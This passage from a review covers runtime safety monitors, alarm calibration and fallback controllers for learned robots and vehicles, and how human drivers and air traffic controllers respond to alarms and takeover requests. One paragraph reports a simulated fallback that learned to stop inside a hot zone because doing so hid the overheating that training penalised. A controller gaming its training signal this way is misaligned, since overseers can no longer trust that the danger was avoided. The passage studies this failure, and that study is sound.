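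Designers can make switching less cautious without giving up the proof by extending the recoverable set at run time or by using a more forceful fallback, which can succeed from states closer to danger. Mehmood and colleagues designed their fallback to move towards safer states as quickly as possible for this reason. Several fallbacks can also cover more states than one. In the idealised simulations of the delivery robot, a choice of two fallbacks let the robot stray 0.44 m from its path on average before an override. This was less than 10% further than the 0.41 m allowed by the better fallback alone, while the other allowed 0.39 m.

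All of these improvements leave less of the margin that the system would need after a regime change. On a dry road, a car that brakes 27 m before an obstacle instead of 68 m avoids braking about two seconds earlier than necessary. But if the road turned to ice during those two seconds, the car could not stop in time. If it approaches an obstacle this way once a minute, a sudden change has about a 3% chance of coming when no detector or fallback can prevent a collision.

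## Tests of monitors on learned controllers

The proofs about fallback switching require calculating a recoverable set, which is usually impossible for a robot that pours from an opaque bottle or a network that steers from camera images. Experimenters then learn the missing parts from recorded runs, including a model that predicts danger, an alarm threshold and sometimes the fallback controller itself. Most of the evidence that these learned parts work comes from tests.

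The designs are older than the tests of 2025 and 2026. In 2022 Sinha and colleagues argued that out-of-distribution data should be judged by their effect on the whole robot. In 2023 Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone published fallback-safe model predictive control, which combines a runtime monitor with a planner that has a fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a NASA design for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by camera. If the active neural network performs badly, the monitor switches to a second network, or to a verified fallback if neither network is adequate.

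### Alarms and outcomes

Some experimenters let each run continue to its natural end, even after an alarm, and count how often alarms and bad outcomes coincide. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated aircraft. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it with robot arms, except in an appendix on steering the robot's policy.

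Other experimenters carry out the override and measure what happens next. This group is larger, with four studies against two.

- Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a real robot arm for two kitchen tasks.
- Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic.
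- Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, simulated four standard control problems.
- *LabGuard* (2026) attached monitors based on written laboratory rules to learned robot policies in a simulator.

Counting methods instead of studies would reverse the order, because Park and colleagues also scored 12 other alarm methods.

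| Experiment | Learned part | Signal | Threshold set from | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues, flight test | Monitor only | Predicted state 0.25 s ahead | 50 unsafe runs | Alarm only |
| Park and colleagues, robot arms | Controller and monitor | The controller's internal activity | Successful runs | Alarm only |
| Kim and colleagues, pouring rice | Controller and monitor | Predicted probability of a spill | 50 spills | Arm stops moving |
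| Kim and colleagues, melting wax | Monitor and fallback | Predicted overheating | Fixed by hand | Learned fallback takes over |
| Tabbara and colleagues, overtaking | Monitor and fallback | Predicted safety margin | 10,000 simulated states | Learned fallback takes over |
| Wu and colleagues, control problems | Models inside the controller | Error in the predicted safety margin | Errors so far, updated at every step | Controller keeps a wider margin |

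A test in which nobody acts on the alarm can't show whether acting would have helped. When the system does act, it changes the rest of the run, and the experimenter may never learn whether the override was necessary. Kim and colleagues avoided this second problem by deciding in advance whether each bottle held rice, so they knew that stopping an empty one was unnecessary.

The monitors in *LabGuard* intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% on every task and did not reduce task success. In the main experiments, however, the count of violations came from the safety layer's own log, which would not record a hazard that the rules leave out. A low intervention rate can therefore mean few false alarms or many misses. Only one controlled pouring test included an independent check of outcomes.

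### Calibrating on successful runs

Park and colleagues monitored robot controllers called vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small second network takes the controller's internal activity up to the present as input and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. They trained this network on whole runs labelled as successes or failures, with no record of when a failure began.

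SAFE, an earlier monitor, marks every step of a failed run as a failure, even though a robot that drops a carrot at the last moment has done most of the task correctly. The training for Hide-and-Seek instead pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful one, and the scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run above those before it. When Park and colleagues marked all the steps in a run alike and kept nearly everything else the same, accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

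A score needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm. Park and colleagues set theirs as follows.

1. Set aside successful runs that played no part in training. Extend the shorter ones to a common length by repeating their last score.
2. From 30% of these runs, calculate the average score at each time step and the spread around it. The spread is the largest distance from the average at that step, leaving out the most unusual runs.
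3. For each of the other runs, subtract the average from the score at every step and divide by the spread. Record the largest result.
4. Choose a permitted false-alarm rate α, and find the value h that only a share α of the recorded results exceed.
5. In use, raise an alarm when the score reaches the average for that step plus h times the spread.

Suppose there are 99 runs in the third step and α is 20%. Then h is the 80th smallest of the 99 results, say 1.6. If the average score at some point in a run is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05, the threshold there is 0.10 + 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.18. The result for a new successful run that resembles the calibration runs is equally likely to take any of 100 places among the 99 results. Twenty of those places are above h, so the probability of at least one false alarm during the run is 20%. Whole runs must be exchangeable for this to hold, but the readings within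 a run need not be, so they can be correlated.

The calibration uses only successful runs, so it cannot limit the number of missed failures. A monitor that gave each run one random score, unrelated to the robot's behavior, could be calibrated the same way. It would meet the guarantee by raising an alarm in 20% of successful runs, but it would also catch only 20% of failed ones. A monitor's ability to detect failures comes entirely from its training, and only a test with failed runs can measure it.

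Even the limit on false alarms depends on the regime. If dimmer lighting raised every score by 0.1, most successful runs might cross the threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only approximately when they calibrate on one set of tasks and test on another. The monitor would also miss a new kind of failure that left the controller's internal activity unchanged, because the score would stay low.

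The permitted false-alarm rates are also high, with the main results averaged over α of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, a robot that successfully completes one-minute tasks would stop needlessly about every five minutes. With n calibration runs, this kind of guarantee cannot limit the rate to less than 1/(n + 1). Limiting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would therefore require at least 599,999 successful one-minute calibration runs, or about 10,000 hours of operation.

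### Calibrating on unsafe runs

Designers who care more about misses can reverse the procedure and calibrate on runs that went wrong. Feldman and colleagues simulated a flight test in which a pilot applies the rudder in one direction and then the other, for one second each. The test is meant to measure the aircraft's response, which isn't known exactly beforehand. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

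The monitor takes the last three sets of measurements, 0.05 s apart, and predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares the prediction with stored examples and raises an alarm if the nearest unsafe example is close enough relative to the nearest safe one. To set the threshold for an alarm, Feldman and colleagues simulated aircraft with random characteristics until 50 runs had become unsafe. For a permitted miss rate of 10%, they would choose the threshold that catches 46 of these 50. By the same ranking argument as before, a new unsafe run then goes undetected with a probability of 5/51, or just under 10%.

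They repeated the training on ten datasets and tested the monitors on 500 trajectories. The miss rate stayed below the permitted level across the range they tried. This calibration does not limit the false-alarm rate, which is shown only as a curve. The false-alarm rate was lower than for every alternative except one, which applied the known limit to the predicted sideways acceleration. A designer who can write down the dangerous quantity may therefore not need a learned score. The prediction did matter, though, because using the current acceleration instead gave worse results.

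The test aircraft came from the same distribution as the calibration aircraft, so the test did not include a new regime. Nobody tested whether a pilot can abort the manoeuvre in the quarter of a second that the alarm allows.

The rice bottle experiment measured both kinds of error after a real override. Kim and colleagues trained a robot arm to tip an opaque bottle over a plate. They counted a spill of more than five grains as unsafe. The monitor uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will sense next if it makes a given movement. About once every half-second, the world model simulates the next second of planned movement. If the highest predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold, the arm stops.

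Kim and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 50 spills, allowing a miss rate of 12%. For each spill, they recorded the highest probability predicted for the movement that caused it, and they set the threshold at the sixth lowest of these 50 values. A new spill of the same kind has a 6/51 (11.8%) chance of scoring below the threshold.

One version of the monitor had only a camera, which cannot see into the bottle. It predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, so calibration lowered its threshold to 2%. A second version, which also had a touch sensor in the gripper, had a threshold of 24%. Kim and colleagues tested each version on 50 filled and 50 empty bottles.

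| Monitor's inputs | Filled bottle, spilled anyway | Empty bottle, stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Both versions came close to the permitted miss rate, and with 50 trials the difference between 12% and 14% is not meaningful. The camera-only monitor did so by stopping 86% of filled bottles and 82% of empty ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Calibration could change the balance between spills and needless stops, but only the touch sensor reduced the total number of errors.

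Fifty unsafe runs are also too few to guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing at most one miss in 10,000 would require 9,999 unsafe runs, which are feasible to collect from simulated aircraft but not from real crashes.

### Results on unseen tasks

Park and colleagues kept some tasks out of training and calibration. They tested three robot policies, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, on two simulated collections of tasks and on a real arm. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Random guessing scores 50%. Each cell gives the result on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. LogpZO, the score from an earlier method called FAIL-Detect, measures how unusual the controller's internal activity is.

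| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE | LogpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation (LIBERO-10) | 85.2%, 83.4% | 82.3%, 77.5% | 65.8%, 54.5% |
| π₀, simulation (LIBERO-10) | 88.5%, 89.2% | 87.0%, 80.1% | 78.6%, 68.1% |
| π₀.₅, simulation (VLABench) | 85.6%, 71.3% | 78.8%, 64.1% | 61.8%, 67.4% |
| π₀.₅, real arm, cube tasks | 96.6%, 91.4% | 99.2%, 79.7% | 69.9%, 66.0% |
| π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen tasks | 96.8%, 97.2% | 78.4%, 87.8% | 89.5%, 83.7% |

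SAFE was nearly perfect on the cube tasks it had seen but scored almost 20 points lower on those it had not. A good score under familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence of performance under unfamiliar ones. Hide-and-Seek lost less in most cases, but it dropped 14 points on VLABench. The unusualness scores, which are the closest to a regime-change detector, often did poorly on unseen tasks, probably because a new task is unusual whether or not the robot succeeds at it. The team that designed Hide-and-Seek produced all these figures, although it tuned the competing methods by the same procedure.

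Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how errors are split between false alarms and misses. A score of 83% could mean 17% false alarms and 17% misses, or 5% false alarms and 29% misses. A designer needs both rates to weigh the annoyance of false alarms to passengers against the risk of hitting a lorry.

The first score also leaves out timing, so an alarm in a failed run counts as correct even if it comes after the mug has hit the floor. Park and colleagues therefore report a second score that gives less credit for late alarms. The difference between the two scores implies that, for OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the average correct alarm came between 34% and 51% of the way through the run. A language model given the videos placed the start of the failures at 40% on average. Many alarms thus probably came near the start of the failure, but the comparison does not show whether the robot could still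 have recovered. Showing that would require a deadline for intervening in each failure, and an override to test that deadline.

A monitor's computing time can also use up the time available to respond. Park and colleagues compared their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, with a general vision-language model that judged the video frame by frame. The vision-language model reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, against 84% for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds for each judgement instead of a thousandth of a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 46 m in 2.3 seconds.

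### Overrides that fail

A correct alarm is of little use if the fallback does the wrong thing. In their second task, Kim and colleagues had the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The ordinary controller left the pan there, and the override was supposed to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The team trained the monitor and the fallback together in a world model.

The system lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and a thermal camera, but in only three of 20 when it had the colour camera alone. In the other 17, the fallback left the pan on the heat. The colour images contained little information about temperature, so the world model had not learned that lifting the pan cools the wax.

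A simulated version shows how such a fallback can go wrong. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows the overheating only after the vehicle has left. A fallback trained on these images stopped the vehicle inside the zone, because training had penalised visible overheating and stopping there kept it hidden. A fallback trained with thermal images drove the vehicle out. A test of the alarm alone would not have exposed this problem, because it never runs the fallback.

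As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a third system that received only colour images but also had to predict the thermal image. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its timing was less precise. It intervened at about 67 °C on average (standard deviation 4 °C), compared with about 71 °C (standard deviation 1.5 °C) for the system with both cameras. Training with extra sensors can therefore help a fallback learn what to do, even if the deployed system still cannot measure how close the danger is.

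In the overtaking experiment, Tabbara and colleagues wrote a simple controller that drives a simulated car forward without avoiding other traffic. They trained five fallbacks that differed only in their random starting values. Each has its own estimate of the *safety margin*, which is how far the car will stay from a collision or the road's edge if that fallback takes over now.

Learned estimates of the margin can be too optimistic, so Tabbara and colleagues measured the error. They took 10,000 states from simulated runs, let the fallback drive from each, and compared the margin it achieved with the predicted margin. They then reduced every prediction by enough to cover 94% of the overestimates. The fallback takes over when the reduced margin for the next step is zero or less. The table shows the outcomes of 50 trials for each case.

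| System | Allowance | Trials with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| No override | none | 46% |
| Fallback 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Fallback 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Fallback 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Fallback 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Fallback 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

Every fallback made the car safer than it was without an override. But the systems with the largest allowances, which should be the most cautious, had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large allowance triggers the override while the car is still far from danger. The fallback was trained mainly in states close to danger, so an early switch puts it in unfamiliar ones.

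Another, simpler explanation is that the worst-trained fallback would have both the largest allowance, because its estimate was badly wrong, and the most crashes, even if early switching did no harm. Changing the allowance for a single fallback would distinguish between the two explanations. Tabbara and colleagues did this, and violations did not fall steadily as caution increased, which fits their account. But with 50 trials per setting, chance could produce much the same pattern.

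A system that combines all five fallbacks switches only if every estimate predicts danger, and then uses the fallback with the best predicted margin. When it could change fallback at each step, it had violations in two of 50 trials (4%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The observed rate was close to that of the best single fallback and far better than that of the worst, so the combination is useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance which fallback is worst.

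The allowance has no firm guarantee after deployment, because calibration assumes that the car will meet states like the 10,000 recorded ones. The new allowance changes when the car switches, which in turn changes the states it reaches. Tabbara and colleagues therefore rerun the finished system from fresh starting positions and calculate its failure rate from those runs. This accounts for the effect of the switching rule, but not for a change in the traffic.

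### Adjusting the margin after a change

All the thresholds so far stay fixed after calibration. Wu and colleagues instead adjust theirs at every step. Their controller uses learned models to predict how each possible command will affect the distance to a safety limit. It permits a command only if the predicted distance exceeds a margin, which it sets from its own past prediction errors. If δ is 10%, for example, the margin is the error that 10% of past predictions exceeded. After each step, the controller updates δ:

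new δ = δ + γ(α − L)

α is the permitted long-run share of violations, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. L is 0 if the latest error was within the margin and 1 if the error exceeded the margin but the system stayed within its limits. If the system also broke a limit, L is 1 + β × severity, where severity runs from 0 to 1 and β sets its weight.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 10, an accurate prediction raises δ by 0.001, so the margin slowly shrinks. A harmless error lowers δ by 0.009. An error that leads to a violation with a cost of 0.5 lowers δ by 0.059, which widens the margin much faster. The standard method, *adaptive conformal inference*, corresponds to β = 0, so it treats all errors alike.

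Wu and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 steps and rewarded the controller for approaching or crossing the limits. On MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the shares of steps outside the limits were as follows.

| Permitted share, α | Standard method | With severity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At α = 10%, the safer version did about 7% worse on the task itself. Another problem used an oscillator whose behaviour changed during the run. In a selected excerpt, both methods left the permitted region after the change. The version with severity returned after one violation, while the standard method had ten in the same period.

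This experiment comes closest to a staged regime change, and the controller needs no separate detector. But the controller learns about the new regime partly by breaking its limits. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so at α = 1% it permits roughly 100 violations in 10,000 steps, and all of them could follow a single change. The guarantee also assumes that an acceptable command always exists. A car on ice with a lorry 50 m ahead has no such command, and its first violation would be the crash. The method suits systems that can recover from small violations, such as a heater that briefly runs too warm.

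### Staged changes and real ones

In a staged test, an experimenter can run the same system with and without the override, which is rarely possible in daily operation. Running the simulated car without the override showed that it left the road or collided in 46% of trials. Simulators can also produce thousands of unsafe runs without hurting anyone. A single failure in a staged test can be enough to reject a design, as with the fallback that left the wax on the hotplate.

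An experimenter also knows exactly when a staged change begins and could therefore measure detection delay, but these studies make little use of this. The simulated aircraft kept its characteristics throughout the manoeuvre, the bottle was full or empty from the start, and the unseen tasks were new from the first step. Wu and colleagues changed conditions during a run, but their method has no separate alarm whose delay could be measured. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how quickly a monitor for a learned controller would detect a change such as a dry road turning to ice.

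The choice of changes also limits the results. The ship simulation by Vázquez and colleagues represented conditions outside the operational design domain, such as faster traffic, by randomly altering a table of probabilities. The method uses the same kind of table to decide which situations to avoid. Its successes show that it can often find a safer plan once it has the altered probabilities, but not whether a real ship could estimate them in time. Real changes also tend to affect several things at once. Fog, for example, obscures the camera's view, slows other vessels and makes their crews less predictable. Independent random alterations are unlikely to reproduce that combination.

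Simulated physics can mislead even when the experimenters choose the right change. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested stayed within its limit in the simulation that matched the proof, but the physical robot went far beyond it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using real robot arms, as did Park and colleagues in part, but both groups closely controlled the laboratory conditions.

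A staged test cannot show how often a dangerous change occurs in use. Kim and colleagues filled half of their test bottles, and about two-thirds of the stops by the monitor that used touch prevented a likely spill. If only one bottle in a thousand were full and the error rates stayed the same, about one stop in 465 would prevent a likely spill.

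## Experiments with human operators

A robot arm that stops needlessly loses a few seconds and responds to the next alarm just as it did to the last. Escalation passes the decision to a person, who remembers the earlier alarms and responds differently because of them. That person may also be busy with something else, and needs time to work out what is happening. Whether escalation succeeds depends partly on how many of the alarms are real.

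### How many alarms are real

Suppose a dangerous regime change occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of these changes but raises a false alarm on 1% of all other trips. A million trips would then include 100 dangerous changes, of which the detector would catch 99. The other 999,900 trips would produce 9,999 false alarms, so about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that only a small share of collision warnings would precede a real collision, because the *base rate* of collisions (how often they occur) is so low. This would be true even of the sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates that engineers could already build.

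Someone who makes two trips a day with this detector would get about seven false alarms a year and encounter a dangerous change once every 14 years. On a mountain road where 1 trip in 100 turns dangerous, half of the same detector's alarms would be real, so it would seem far better.

To make half the alarms real at the original base rate, designers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about 1 trip in 10,000. By the delay law, this would lengthen the average delay only modestly, so it is worth doing unless the deadline is tight.

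Even if only 1% of alarms are real, a driver should slow down at every one, provided that slowing down would prevent a crash and that a crash is more than a hundred times as bad as slowing down needlessly. The experiments below test whether people do this.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two ways people respond to a detector in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. *Compliance* is the tendency to take the action an alarm calls for, and *reliance* is the tendency to take no action while there is no alarm. A driver who brakes at every ice alarm is highly compliant, while one who reads a book until an alarm sounds is highly reliant.

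Frequent false alarms should lower only an ideal operator's compliance, the tendency to act on an alarm, because they are no reason to doubt the system when it is silent. Missed detections should lower only reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well when there is no alarm.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine two scales into one number and check it against a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure.

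One group had no help with the gauge. The others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect for one of these groups, gave many false alarms for another, and missed most failures for the third. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
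|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | none | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Trials correctly left silent | none | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Participants' detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | not applicable | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

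The detection score d′ measures how well a participant separates failures from normal trials, and someone who guesses scores zero. Participants whose aid was prone to false alarms scored lower and responded more slowly than those with no aid. The aid prone to misses did not significantly change either measure, because its users kept watching the gauge and went along with it on only 5% of the failures it missed. When it raised an alarm, they agreed every time and responded about as fast as participants with the perfect aid.

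False alarms also lowered reliance on the aid. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, but its users tracked the target less accurately than users of the perfect aid even when there was no alarm, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. Tracking was worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. The difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so the evidence that false alarms do more harm comes from the gauge task.

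Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Alarms grab attention, and the false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 of them, while the miss-prone aid gave 8. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed failures, so they may damage trust in the aid as a whole. The experimental design may also have contributed, because the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent on only 8 of 80 trials, which gave participants little chance to learn that they could trust its silence.

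This aid's alarms were also right 56% of the time, far more often than the 1% in the base-rate example. If people respond slowly to alarms that are usually right, a driver is unlikely to respond well to alarms that are nearly always wrong. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, cite Sorkin and Woods's earlier finding that a person with an automated aid may outperform a person alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

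### The "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

The *cry wolf effect* is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. Air traffic controllers ought to be prone to it, because many of their alerts are unnecessary. Their computers issue a *conflict alert* when two aircraft appear to be heading for a loss of separation, which means coming closer together than the rules allow. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route control were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings about aircraft flying too low.

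Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities to examine whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them later. They checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long the change took. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later, and losses of separation were no more common there.

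Of the alarms from the students' false-alarm-prone aid, 44% were false, almost the same share as in the radar records, so this share cannot explain why the controllers did so much better. A more likely reason is that the controllers did not depend on the alerts. They watch the traffic continuously, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert came. The students had to leave the tracking task to read an awkward gauge.

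The kind of false alarm may also matter. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish a false alarm, which is random and makes no sense to the driver, from an *unnecessary alarm*, which occurs when the algorithm classes a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. A controller who has already told one aircraft to turn can see why the computer still predicts a conflict, so the unnecessary alert gives no reason to think that the computer is broken. The students had no such explanation for their false alarms.

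The radar study is also weaker evidence than an experiment. It compared only five facilities, and those with the most false alerts may have had more experienced staff or simpler traffic. Because controllers often acted early, the study doesn't show how they would respond to an alert about a conflict they had overlooked, which is when they would need it most.

We also can't learn much about a system with 99% false alerts from a study with 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. With only two real alerts in that time, controllers had almost no chance to learn that an alert could be real.

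A passenger watching a film in a self-driving car is in much the same position as the students. The passenger has not been following the road, so they can't anticipate an alarm and need time to judge whether it is real.

### How quickly drivers take over

A car that needs its driver to resume control issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car reaches the obstacle or another limit of the automation. *Takeover time* is the time from the request until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control.

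Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, measured takeover times in a BMW driving simulator. The automated car travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while its driver worked on a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an accident, and the car issued a takeover request. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had one of 7 seconds. A separate group drove the whole route manually. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones.

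| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, on average | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, on average | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with more time responded later but also had more time left for the manoeuvre. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times they collected, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

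How fast people can move explains little of this range. The participants who took nearly 20 seconds on average had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* cites an earlier review in which median takeover times were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer for drivers without time pressure than for those under it. A long takeover time in an experiment may therefore mean that the driver was slow, or only that they chose to check the mirrors first.

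Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to isolate single causes. The table gives the average differences. The averages for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
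| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Request given, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

If a person had to brake instead of the fallback controller, even an average takeover would be too slow for the car that meets ice 80 m before the lorry. With a detection delay of 0.44 s and a takeover time of 2.72 s, the car travels 63 m before braking begins and needs 131 m in total to stop.

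The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). Some participants never responded, and the reported averages exclude them and so make drivers look faster than they were.

### How long it takes to regain good control

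A driver can brake without understanding the traffic. In the motorway experiment, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The lane was always empty, so nobody hit anything there, but Gold and colleagues note that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a collision with either time budget. Three drivers in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

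Drivers who had been using the automation also reached peak accelerations two to three times as high as those who had been driving all along. Those given 7 seconds had more time left after their first action than the manual drivers given 5 seconds, but still manoeuvred more harshly. The researchers conclude that two extra seconds could not fully make up for having lost track of the road.

On a slippery road with μ = 0.3, tyres can produce at most 2.9 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. The drivers who took over from the automation used about twice that on average, so the same manoeuvre on such a road would have sent many of them into a skid. The manual drivers averaged 2.89 m/s² even with the shorter time budget, just within the limit.

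The experiment ended at the obstacle, so it shows that many drivers were not driving as well as the manual group within 7 seconds, but not how long they needed to do so. The meta-analysis does not answer this either, because it covered takeover time and not the quality of the driving afterwards. Some later summaries overlook this distinction, including Liang's (2025) systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, which credits the meta-analysis with finding that longer time budgets generally improve performance as well as lengthening takeover times. The evidence on performance comes from other work, including the BMW experiment and a 2015 review of 11 studies by Radlmayr and Bengler.

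A fast takeover can be a bad sign. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers braked or steered quickly but hazardously when they had little time or a heavy mental workload. They advise designers to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than aim for short takeover times for their own sake.

### The transition time in UN Regulation 157

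*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which take over all the driving on motorway-type roads (British Vehicle Certification Agency, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The original 2021 version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to the GlobalAutoRegs register entry *UN R157*. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

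After issuing a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", the car has to keep driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and concluded that 10 seconds seems to be an adequate time budget. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. But a few drivers would probably still be too slow with 10 seconds. If first steering times in the 7-second group followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution common for response times, about one driver in 800 would need more than 10 seconds. This is a rough extrapolation from at most 13 people, who were all awake.

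The 10 seconds in the regulation also differ from the time budgets in the experiments. In the simulator, a driver who did nothing would have hit the crashed vehicles, but under the regulation the car can still slow down and stop by itself. This makes the regulation safer than the comparison suggests, provided that the automation can still drive properly for those 10 seconds.

After a regime change, an automated car may not be able to drive safely until the driver takes over. At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed covers 361 m during a 10-second transition, and if its controller still assumes a dry road, it may leave the lane in the first bend. A transition time of this kind is suitable when the car can predict where it will need the driver, such as at the end of the motorway. If it suddenly meets ice, the car has to slow down by itself while it waits for the driver.

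In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A proposed supplement to Regulation 157 would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 185.

### Graded alarms and other remedies

A *graded alarm* has two or more levels, depending on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the detector from the base-rate example also has a stricter threshold, which 80 of the 100 dangerous changes cross and only 1 in 10,000 other trips does. A million trips then produce 180 strong alarms, of which 44% are real, and 9,918 weak alarms, of which about 1 in 520 is real. The car could slow down by itself at a weak alarm and call the driver only at a strong one. The driver would get 180 requests per million trips instead of 10,098, but for 19 of the dangerous changes the car would slow down without calling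 the driver.

The students' results give some reason to expect that this would help. The students responded in 0.37 seconds to alarms that were always right, and in 1.69 seconds to alarms that were right 56% of the time. But no student received both kinds, so the experiment does not test whether people can keep trusting strong alarms while they learn to discount weak ones. The strong alarms in the example would also be right only 44% of the time, less often than the alarms that slowed the students down, so designers would need a stricter threshold for strong alarms to get the fast response.

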